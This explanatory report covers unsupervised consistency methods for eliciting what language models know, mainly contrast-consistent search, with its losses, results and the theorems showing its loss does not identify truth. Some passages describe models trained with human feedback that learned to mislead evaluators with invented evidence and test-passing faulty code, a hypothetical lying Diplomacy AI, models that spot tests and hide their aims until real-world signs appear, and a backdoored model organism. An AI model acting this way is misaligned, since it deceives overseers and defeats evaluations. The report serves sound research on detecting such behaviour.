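# Unsupervised consistency objectives for eliciting what AI models know or want, and how they fail

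## Why elicit without labels, and what a consistency constraint is

Unsupervised consistency objectives are methods for eliciting what a language model knows without showing it any correct answers. They score a set of answers only by how well the answers fit together, for instance by checking that the model does not rate both a statement and its negation as true. Researchers turned to these methods because they expect to ask AI systems questions whose answers no person can supply or check. The two best-known methods are contrast-consistent search (2022), which looks for consistent patterns in a model's internal state, and internal coherence maximization (2025), which looks for a consistent set of answers. Both try to elicit something like a model's beliefs. Whether any such method could elicit a model's goals is a harder and largely open question.

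### The basic terms

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. A phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank" uses a tiny one. Nobody writes a large model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting the strength of the connections between simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer turns its input into a somewhat more abstract form.

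The numbers that these layers compute while the model processes a text are its activations. They are roughly like the dozens of readings that a car's engine computer tracks but doesn't show on the dashboard. A mechanic can see those readings with the right cable, and activations can be read out too, but they don't come with names.

A label is the answer attached to a training example, usually by a person, such as a mark that an email is spam. A simple spam filter learns a weight for each word from thousands of these labels, then files a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to a high enough total. A probe is the same sort of small classifier, but its inputs are a model's activations instead of words. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability, for example the probability that the statement the model has just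 processed is true.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. If you type a quiz question into one, it may well reply with another, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. Base models have not learned to take turns or follow instructions, so *The Assistant Axis* (2026) obtained self-descriptions from two of them by writing the opening words and letting the models finish. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot with a second round of training, called post-training. Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a base model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and other agents, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant (summarized in *Story Imprinting*, 2026).

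Elicitation means getting a model to reveal or use something it already represents, rather than teaching it something new. Most methods in this report start from a base model, on the theory that training on prediction alone has already taught it a great deal.

### Where human labels run out

People usually train a model to answer correctly by showing it correct answers, or by rating its answers and training it toward higher ratings. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problems with these two methods. A model trained to imitate human writing picks up human mistakes. If most writers believe that bats are blind, the model learns to predict "blind" in a sentence about bats. A model trained on ratings learns to produce whatever raters reward, including errors they can't detect. Burns and colleagues add that a larger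 model won't fix either problem, because the fault lies in the training objective and has little to do with how capable the model is.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence for the second failure. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and the main model then trains to score well with it. The experiments used two models of about seven billion connection weights, small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Paid evaluators judged the outputs, with three minutes per question and ten per program. After the training, evaluators approved outputs more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the setup, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.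 In one question-answering setup, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests an evaluator would think to run.

It is less clear how much this shows about the limits of human judgment, because the evaluators were in a hurry. The reference answers for the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer those questions well enough when they had time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of people lacking the ability to judge. Five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and tried to pick the man's. They were right 60% of the time on a test set. A language model reached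 80% when it had correct labels, and also when it had only its own consistent guesses, but it did worse with the annotators' labels. This is one narrow task with a handful of annotators, but their labels held the model back despite being perfectly consistent with one another.

One response is to use only trustworthy human labels. Easy-to-hard generalization trains on examples that people can check with confidence, in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. For example, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of math word problems. The weakness of this approach is that the result may not carry over. Consistency methods avoid this problem by using no labels.

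### What a model outputs and what it represents

Giving up labels makes sense only if the model contains better information than it puts into words. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. The AI might learn to lie in its messages while its activations still distinguish the lies from the truth, since it would play badly if it lost track of the real state of the board. Its activations might then be a better guide than its messages to what it has worked out.

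Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap for ordinary facts. They took about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who wrote a certain book or who someone is married to, and drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three openly available chat models. They ranked the answers externally, using only the model's word probabilities, including the probability of "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. They also ranked them internally, using a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe put correct answers above wrong ones more often than the external rankings did, by a relative margin of 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 tries.

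The average covers a wide range, from 57% for a model in Google's Gemma family to 14% for one in Meta's Llama family, and Gekhman and colleagues don't know why. More importantly, they trained their probe with labels, on a separate set of questions. The experiment therefore supports the premise that activations can hold more information than outputs show, but leaves open whether anyone could find that information without labels. Burns and colleagues also require that the model be able to judge whether a statement is true, and that it actually do so while processing the statement. They say it is unclear when both conditions hold.

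### Consistency constraints

A consistency constraint is a rule that relates several answers to one another without specifying which is correct. For example, the answer to "Are cats mammals?" can't be both "yes" and "no". Someone who knows nothing about cats can reject any set of answers that breaks this rule. The probabilities that "yes" is right and that "no" is right must also add up to one. To apply the rule to a model, researchers write the question out twice, once with each answer, and call the result a contrast pair.

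Consistency constraints also apply to preferences. If response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. This constraint also does not determine which response is better.

Such rules exclude many sets of answers, but not nearly enough to identify the correct one on their own. Ten yes-or-no questions make ten contrast pairs, or twenty statements, which can be marked true or false in 1,048,576 ways. The rule that exactly one of "yes" and "no" is right for each question reduces these to 1,024. Only one of the 1,024 is the correct set of answers, and answering each question by coin flip would also satisfy the rule.

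The method therefore depends on which features the model represents. A probe can't produce arbitrary coin flips on new questions. It can only read features that the model's activations already contain in a simple form, and most features break the rule. The two halves of a contrast pair are the same text apart from the last word, so a feature that tracks whether the text mentions an animal takes nearly the same value on both, while the rule requires opposite values. Features for cheerfulness or the topic of the question fail in the same way. Truth flips between the halves because exactly one of them is true. If few other features flip, a search for one that does should find truth without labels. Burns and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. At least one other feature, "ends in the word yes", also flips every time, so contrast-consistent search has to remove it before searching.

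Internal coherence maximization uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Besides rules like the two above, it uses mutual predictability, which is how well the model can infer each label in a set from all the others. The idea is that labels will predict one another if they follow one concept the model has already learned, and that random labels won't.

Both methods still need people. Somebody chooses the questions and writes the rule, and for internal coherence maximization somebody also specifies what the labels mean, for instance "this claim is true" or "response A is more helpful". Wen, Ankner and colleagues concede in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of their method, that it still needs a human to describe the task and gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

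### Accuracy, AUROC and identification

Researchers test these methods on benchmarks that have reference answers, called golden labels. They hide the labels while the method runs, then use them to measure its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match.

Many methods produce a score for each statement, and turning scores into answers takes a cutoff. AUROC grades the scores directly. It is the chance that a random positive example (here, a true statement) gets a higher score than a random negative one:

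AUROC = P(score of a random positive > score of a random negative)

Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.5, accuracy would be only 50%, because 0.4 and 0.6 are on the wrong side of it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is particularly useful when one kind of example is rare. If 99 of 100 computer scripts are harmless, a detector that calls every script harmless has 99% accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Gekhman and colleagues used a closely related measure of knowledge, computed one question at a time.

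Canavan and colleagues point out that label-free methods are most useful where no golden labels exist, and that a failure there can go unnoticed until it does damage. A good benchmark score doesn't rule out such a failure, so it helps to have a standard that doesn't depend on a score. An objective identifies a target if only that target satisfies it best. A feature that tracks what most people would say is true flips between "yes" and "no" just as truth does, so the rule about contrast pairs can't separate the two and doesn't identify truth. On a benchmark of questions that most people get right, a probe that found the popular opinion would still score nearly as well as one that found the truth. The difference would show up only on questions where people are wrong, which are the questions that motivated the methods.

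### Why goals are the harder target

A belief about the world is true or false, and someone may eventually find out which. Goals are different, and *When can we trust model evaluations?*, an essay about testing AI systems in general, explains the difference most clearly. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do a task if it tried, such as copying itself onto other computers. An alignment evaluation measures under what circumstances it would try, for instance whether it would ever argue people out of shutting it down.

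An evaluator can answer the first kind of question by checking the result, in this case whether the copy runs. If they suspect the model is holding back, they can also train it on the task and see whether it improves. This can fail with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior, because a model that never attempts the task gives the training nothing to strengthen. Training on examples prepared in advance mostly avoids this problem, and according to the essay, such tests will probably stay reliable until models are well past human ability.

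None of that helps with finding out a model's goals. If someone trains a model to copy itself and it succeeds, the evaluator learns that it can, but not what it would have done without the training. The remaining option is to observe the model as it is, but a model that recognizes a test can give whichever answer suits it. The essay argues that a cautious model would have the advantage, because checking for signs of the real world is easier than forging them. Such a model could behave well until it saw, for example, the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored, so no evaluator could fake that sign. The argument assumes a patient model with hidden aims, which the essay considers quite likely while granting that others don't. More evidence supports the weaker claim that models notice tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that it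 has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

Existing benchmarks of preferences don't provide labels for what a model wants. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested their method on which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless, the golden labels were the majority vote of four people. High accuracy there is evidence that a model can predict what people prefer, but not evidence about what the model would pursue. It's also not clear whose goals a base model's answers would express if it has learned to simulate many characters, because most of those characters would agree on simple facts, such as that cats are mammals, but much less on what is worth wanting.

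Researchers can create a case where the right answer is known by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a particular property, such as a hidden goal. They can then check whether a detection method finds that property. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether success on model organisms carries over to other models. One probing method had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model organism trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The same method did no better than chance on their own models, which had come to mislead people through ordinary training not designed to produce deception.

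## Contrast-consistent search, its procedure and first results

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on a language model's activations without labels and without changing the model. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt released it in late 2022 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. CCS takes a batch of questions with two possible answers each and produces a probe that can answer new questions.

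### From a question to two lists of numbers

In one example, Burns and colleagues ask whether the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. They call the half of the contrast pair that ends in "positive" x+ and the half that ends in "negative" x−. For a yes-or-no question, x+ ends in "yes" and x− in "no".

Questions with more than two possible answers first have to be reduced to two. For news articles that each belong to one of four topics, Burns and colleagues offered the right topic and one wrong topic, in random order. Including the right topic required knowing it, so they needed labels to build this test, even though the probe was never given them.

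Next, Burns and colleagues run each half of the pair through the model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 1,024 numbers in one of the models they used and 4,096 in another. They keep only the last token's activations, normally from the last layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text, including the answer at the end.

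This choice affected the accuracy of CCS. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 post that re-ran the method with modified code, added a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!". On the last layer of GPT-J, an openly available model that predicts text from left to right, CCS sometimes became much less accurate, while a probe trained with labels did as well as before. With the added words, CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. The post tentatively suggests that the last layer of such a model mostly holds what helps predict the next token, so other things the model worked out may no longer be there.

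### Subtracting the mean of each half

To keep the probe from learning the difference between "yes" and "no", Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activation, then do the same for the "no" texts.

Suppose a single activation is 5 when the text ends in "yes" and 0 when it ends in "no", and that it goes up by 1 if the text is true and down by 1 if it is false. Take four questions whose right answers are yes, no, yes and no. The "yes" texts give 6, 4, 6 and 4, and the "no" texts give −1, 1, −1 and 1. A probe with a cutoff of 2.5 would label every "yes" text true and every "no" text false, which is perfectly consistent but useless. The "yes" texts average 5 and the "no" texts average 0. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1, −1, 1, −1 for the "yes" texts and −1, 1, −1, 1 for the "no" texts, so a positive number means that the text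 is true.

The subtraction can also remove too much. If the right answer to all four questions were yes, the activation would be 6 for every "yes" text and −1 for every "no" text, and subtracting the averages would turn all eight numbers into 0. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets so that each answer was right half the time, which again requires labels. That isn't possible when the answers are unknown, although a moderate imbalance does much less damage than a total one.

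The subtraction also does not guarantee that the remaining difference reflects truth. It removes only the part of the difference that is the same for every question, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most salient remaining feature may not be knowledge.

### The probe and its two losses

As a formula, the probability that the probe gives a text is:

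p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here φ(x) is the list of centered activations, θ is the list of weights and b is a constant added to the weighted sum. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2.2 becomes 0.9, and a sum of −1.4 becomes 0.2. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probability depends on how far along that direction a text's activations lie.

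With labels, one would adjust the weights until the probabilities matched the right answers. CCS replaces the right answers with two penalties, or losses, that depend only on the probe's own outputs. The consistency loss penalizes a pair whose probabilities don't add up to one:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

The confidence loss penalizes a pair in which neither probability is close to zero:

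confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

Training looks for the weights that make the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible. To answer a question afterwards, Burns and colleagues average the two estimates that "yes" is right, one from each half of the pair:

prediction = ½ [p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

Suppose the probe gives the "yes" text 0.9 and the "no" text 0.2. The 0.2 implies a probability of 0.8 for "yes", which is 0.1 away from 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the probe's two probabilities is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The prediction is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85, and the answer is "yes".

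Either loss alone has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is perfectly consistent, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0 for every text has no confidence loss, but it rates both "yes" and "no" as false. The table gives the losses for these cases and a few others.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
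| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that gives every text the same probability can reach a loss of 0.20 at best, by always answering 0.4. A probe with a loss above 0.20 on new questions does worse on consistency and confidence combined than one that ignores its input.

CCS training starts from random weights, and different starts can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues therefore run it ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. Accuracy can still vary widely. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. On some datasets, every start gave nearly the same accuracy. On one that tests whether one sentence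 follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

Schouten and Bloem also tested whether the confidence loss does anything beyond ruling out the 0.5 solution, the purpose Burns and colleagues gave it. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with the confidence loss alone kept an average accuracy of 81% to 100%, depending on the dataset. The all-zero solution wasn't available to these probes because they had no constant b. Without one, the weighted sums of centered activations average to zero, so they can't all be strongly negative. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone got 60% to 70%. A probe can reach the 0.5 solution either by setting its weights to zero or by picking a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes, and the probes without a confidence loss still averaged only 58% to 74%. Their explanation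 is that the confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, and the difference between true and false is often one of these. The confidence loss therefore seems to contribute more to accuracy than the consistency loss, even though only the consistency loss uses the logic of negation.

### Which side is true

The last two rows of the table show that a probe that rates "yes" true and "no" false has zero total loss, as does a probe that does the reverse. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant makes any probe give the opposite answer to each question, so a probe that is right about everything has the same loss as one that is wrong about everything. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes".

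The original formula treats mirror images slightly differently when a pair isn't perfectly consistent. For example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.05, while their mirror image, 0.1 and 0.8, has a total loss of 0.02. The difference depends only on whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than one, so it doesn't help find the truth. Schouten and Bloem remove it with a symmetric confidence loss from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), which is better known for proving that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

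Burns and colleagues handled the sign problem by scoring both assignments on each test set and reporting the better one. A probe that gets 25% of the questions right counts as getting 75% right. This takes one bit of information from the test labels, so no probe can score below 50%.

How much the bit adds to CCS's measured accuracy depends on what an untrained probe would score. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* scored probes with random weights in the same way as CCS probes, and on some of the easier datasets they averaged about 75%. The post concludes that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with coin flips. Burns agreed in a reply but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five.

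A few questions with known answers would be enough to set a probe's sign fairly. If a probe with the correct sign is right 71% of the time, choosing the sign that matches the majority of 25 known answers gives the correct one about 99% of the time. That sign would also apply to questions nobody can answer, as long as the probe tracks the same property there.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups holds the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "whales are fish" in different groups. If the probe does separate true statements from false ones, exactly one of these is true, so "cats are mammals and whales are fish" must be false. The group that the probe puts this combined sentence in is therefore the false one. The method requires no knowledge of cats or whales, but the model has to represent the truth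 of an "and" sentence in the same way as that of a simple one.

Burns and colleagues suggested this could be done in principle. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised. But the condition on the model may not always hold. In about 500 evaluations, *CCS on compound sentences* found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to generalize to compound ones in Llama 2 70B, but did somewhat better in Llama 3 70B.

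In practice, researchers have mostly continued to use labels for this step. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared CCS with their own method on newer models, they reported the better of CCS's two directions, and CCS performed much worse than their method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up statements in model outputs, includes a version of CCS that uses training labels only to decide whether to flip the score. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this kind of probing, avoids the ambiguity with Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to the probe's score and ordinarily also requires some labeled examples.

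### Accuracy on the models of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models that were openly available in 2022, all small and dated by today's standards. GPT-J, with about six billion weights, is the only one built like the models behind current chatbots. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned to fill in missing words. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. UnifiedQA and T0 share that design but had further training on tasks such as answering questions.

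The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of articles, whether one text implies another, the more likely continuation of a short story, yes-or-no questions and physical common sense. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each, or 500 from the smallest, trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They phrased each question in about nine ways, because a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's answers.

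*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares CCS with two other methods. The first is zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes the answer to which it gives the higher probability. Models often lean toward one answer regardless of the question, so a calibrated version shifts the cutoff until the two answers come out equally often. This suits datasets in which the right answers are balanced, and it raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The second is a linear probe trained with labels, which estimates the best accuracy a linear probe could reach.

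| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 (not in the average) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

T0 is outside the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its zero-shot score.

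On average, CCS was four percentage points more accurate than calibrated zero-shot prompting. Burns and colleagues put the sampling error on these averages at 0.8 points or less, so the gain is unlikely to be due to which questions they sampled. The gain varied widely between models. More than 60% of it came from T5, where CCS gained 12.7 points, and CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the probe trained with labels, so most of the information a linear probe could have read from the activations went unused. On GPT-J, CCS answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

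CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. For a given model and dataset, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that still works when a model's outputs are false, rather than one that is more accurate than prompting. They tried to create that situation by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years or that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that has learned to continue text in the same vein might then answer wrongly even if its activations still contained the right answer.

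The prefix had a large effect on only one model, UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. For the other four models in the average, zero-shot accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points, and it rose for two of them.

UnifiedQA's drop in accuracy may come from the oddness of the added text, and not from the model imitating false answers while its activations hold the true ones. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved in much the same way when they replaced the absurd answers with correct ones. They also looked at which words UnifiedQA was inclined to produce on movie reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" ranked highest. With it, those two words lost ground to words unrelated to the review, many of them numbers like those in the prefix. The model could have been copying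 the style of the prefix, as they suggest, but it seems more to have lost track of the question than to have given a wrong answer.

The stability of CCS also depended on where the activations came from. The 83.8% figure is for the encoder. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to UnifiedQA's decoder, the prefix lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. They concluded that intermediate layers are more robust than the layers just before the output, which fits the later results on GPT-J with words added after the answer.

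### What Burns and colleagues concluded

Burns and colleagues took the results as a proof of concept that finding what a model knows may not require any outside source of right answers. Most of their evidence that the probe finds something like truth, and not a quirk of each dataset, came from training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the others, with each dataset's activations centered separately. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The post that re-ran the method supports this for UnifiedQA and GPT-J, finding that one probe trained on all the datasets a model could handle was almost as accurate as separate probes for each.

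Another experiment tested whether CCS only recovers a model's outputs indirectly. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks, gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks to fill, and put the words "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text. The model's predictions at the last token should then be of little use for judging the review. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while a version of zero-shot prompting reached 71.6%. This is better evidence than the misleading prefix experiment that activations can be more informative than outputs, though it covers one model and one easy dataset.

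Burns and his coauthors made no claim about deception, because they knew of no suitable test in which a model deliberately lies. The Diplomacy player whose activations might reveal its lies is only a hypothetical example in their paper. In his reply to the 2023 post, Burns wrote that he still doubted that current models had beliefs in any deep sense.

The same exchange included a disagreement about what counts as success. The paper's chart of CCS showed the probe's answers in two groups, near 0 and near 1, but the post established that these were answers to the training questions. On new questions, the probe often rated "yes" and "no" as both true or both false, and its loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 it would get by always answering 0.4. Accuracy held up anyway, because the probe was usually more confident in whichever of the two ratings was right. For example, if it gives the correct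 "yes" text 0.95 and the "no" text 0.6, the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.6 is 0.675, which favors "yes".

Burns accepted the correction about the chart but thought the loss on new questions mattered much less than accuracy. He sees CCS as a way of sorting statements into two groups, and since it needs no labels, one can always include the difficult questions in the training batch. But nobody can measure accuracy on questions that no person can answer. A low loss on the training batch is weak evidence, because the same probe can have a high loss on the next batch.

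## What the consistency loss leaves undetermined

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google proved that a low CCS loss is not by itself evidence that a probe has found truth, because any yes-or-no feature of a question has a version that takes opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair. A low loss would be good evidence if few features other than truth did this, as CCS assumes.

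### Every yes-or-no feature has a probe with zero loss

Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It could stand for the right answer, for whether the question mentions an animal, or for whether it has an even number of letters. According to the first theorem, some probe has the lowest possible loss and answers every question as h does. The proof constructs that probe by giving the "yes" text the value of h and the "no" text the opposite value:

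p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

Substituting these into the formulas for CCS gives:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

prediction = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The CCS loss is the sum of two squares, so its minimum possible value is zero. A probe can reach zero with any assignment h of yes or no to the questions. The correct answers are only one such h, so the CCS loss does not identify truth.

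"Mentions an animal" has the same value on both halves of a pair, so it can't satisfy the consistency loss by itself. The probe in the proof combines it with the last word of the text, giving 1 to texts that mention an animal and end in "yes" and to texts that mention no animal and end in "no". This combination flips within every pair. Any feature that stays constant within pairs can be combined with the last word in the same way, so the logic of negation doesn't distinguish truth from these combinations. Burns and colleagues may still be right that few features in a language model behave like truth, but that depends on which combinations the model happens to represent.

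The questions "Are cats mammals?", "Are whales fish?" and "Is Paris in France?" have eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers. For each set, the table gives the zero-loss probe and a feature that produces the same answers.

| Answers | p(x+) | p(x−) | Total loss | Correct | A feature with these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | the question is in English |
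| yes, yes, no | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 | it is about animals |
| yes, no, yes | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 | the right answer is "yes" |
| yes, no, no | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | it mentions cats |
| no, yes, yes | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 | it does not mention cats |
| no, yes, no | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 of 3 | it is about a sea animal |
| no, no, yes | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | it is about a city |
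| no, no, no | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 | it contains a number |

### Changing a probe's answers without changing its loss

A trained probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. By the second theorem, which covers such probes, any probe can be modified to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss.

The recipe handles one question at a time. If the probe already gives the chosen answer, leave its two probabilities alone. If it doesn't, replace each probability p with 1 − p. A pair rated 0.9 and 0.2, which means "yes", becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which means "no". The consistency loss stays the same because the two versions differ only in sign inside the square:

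[(1 − p(x+)) + (1 − p(x−)) − 1]² = [1 − p(x+) − p(x−)]² = [p(x+) + p(x−) − 1]²

For the other loss, the theorem needs the symmetric version, which treats probabilities near 1 the same as probabilities near 0:

symmetric confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}²

Replacing p with 1 − p only reorders the four numbers in the brackets. In the example, the smallest is 0.1 both before and after, so the total loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 in both cases. The prediction goes from 0.85 to 0.15, and the answer changes with it. (The proof passes over one exception. A prediction of exactly 0.5 is still 0.5 after the change.)

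The sign problem of CCS is the special case where every answer flips at once, and one bit from the labels resolves it. But by the second theorem, each answer can flip separately without changing the loss, so the loss leaves one bit undetermined for every question.

### When a linear probe can produce any labelling

The theorems don't show that CCS would find any of these probes, or even that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The probes in the proofs can be any function of the text, but a CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations.

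Suppose an activation goes up by 3 when a text mentions an animal and by 5 when it ends in "yes". For two questions about animals and two about other things, the "yes" texts give 8, 8, 5 and 5, and the "no" texts give 3, 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting each group's average (6.5 and 1.5) leaves 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5 in both groups. The two halves of each pair now have the same value, so no weight on this activation can make them differ. A linear probe could base its answers on whether a question is about an animal only if another activation responded to the combination, for example by going up only when a question about an animal ends in "yes".

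It's possible to count how many labellings a linear probe can produce. CCS answers "yes" when its prediction is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−). The sigmoid function always rises, and the constant b is part of both weighted sums, so b cancels and the condition becomes:

θ · [φ(x+) − φ(x−)] > 0

Each question is therefore a single point, the difference between its two centered activations, and the probe's answer depends on which side of a flat boundary through zero that point is on. Centering also makes these differences add up to zero over the training questions, so they can't all be on the same side. This means a CCS probe can't answer all "yes" or all "no" on the training questions, which rules out two of the eight labellings in the table.

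Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) cannot find the correct labelling if every right answer is "yes". *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an imbalance between "yes" and "no" among the right answers hurts CCS and other methods that use contrast pairs.

In 1965, Thomas Cover proved how many labellings a flat boundary through zero can produce. For N points in d dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them, the number is:

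C(N, d) = 2 × [1 + (N−1 choose 1) + (N−1 choose 2) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

In the example, the three differences add up to zero, so they lie in a plane. The formula gives C(3, 2) = 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, which matches the count above. When there are at least as many dimensions as points, all 2^N labellings are possible. With twice as many points as dimensions, exactly half are. The share then falls quickly as points are added, and for 40 points in ten dimensions it's about one in 1,900.

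To reach a low loss, a probe must not only give the chosen answers but also put both texts in each pair on the proper side of its cutoff, so each question counts as two points. GPT-J has 4,096 activations per token, and 600 training questions in a single phrasing make 1,200 texts. Unless there is a coincidental linear relationship among the texts' activations, a linear probe can fit any labelling of the 600 questions except the two constant ones, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Schouten and Bloem point out that training sets for probes often have fewer examples than the model has dimensions.

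Burns and colleagues were usually in a less extreme position, because they trained on all of the roughly nine phrasings of each question together and UnifiedQA has only 1,024 activations per token. Their probes may therefore have been unable to fit many labellings. But the counting helps explain why probes could be confident and consistent on training questions and then rate both "yes" and "no" as true on new ones. The 2023 post that reported this problem recommended more data or a stronger penalty on large weights. In its experiments, removing the penalty made the loss on new questions much worse and reduced accuracy somewhat.

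### What chooses among the low-loss probes

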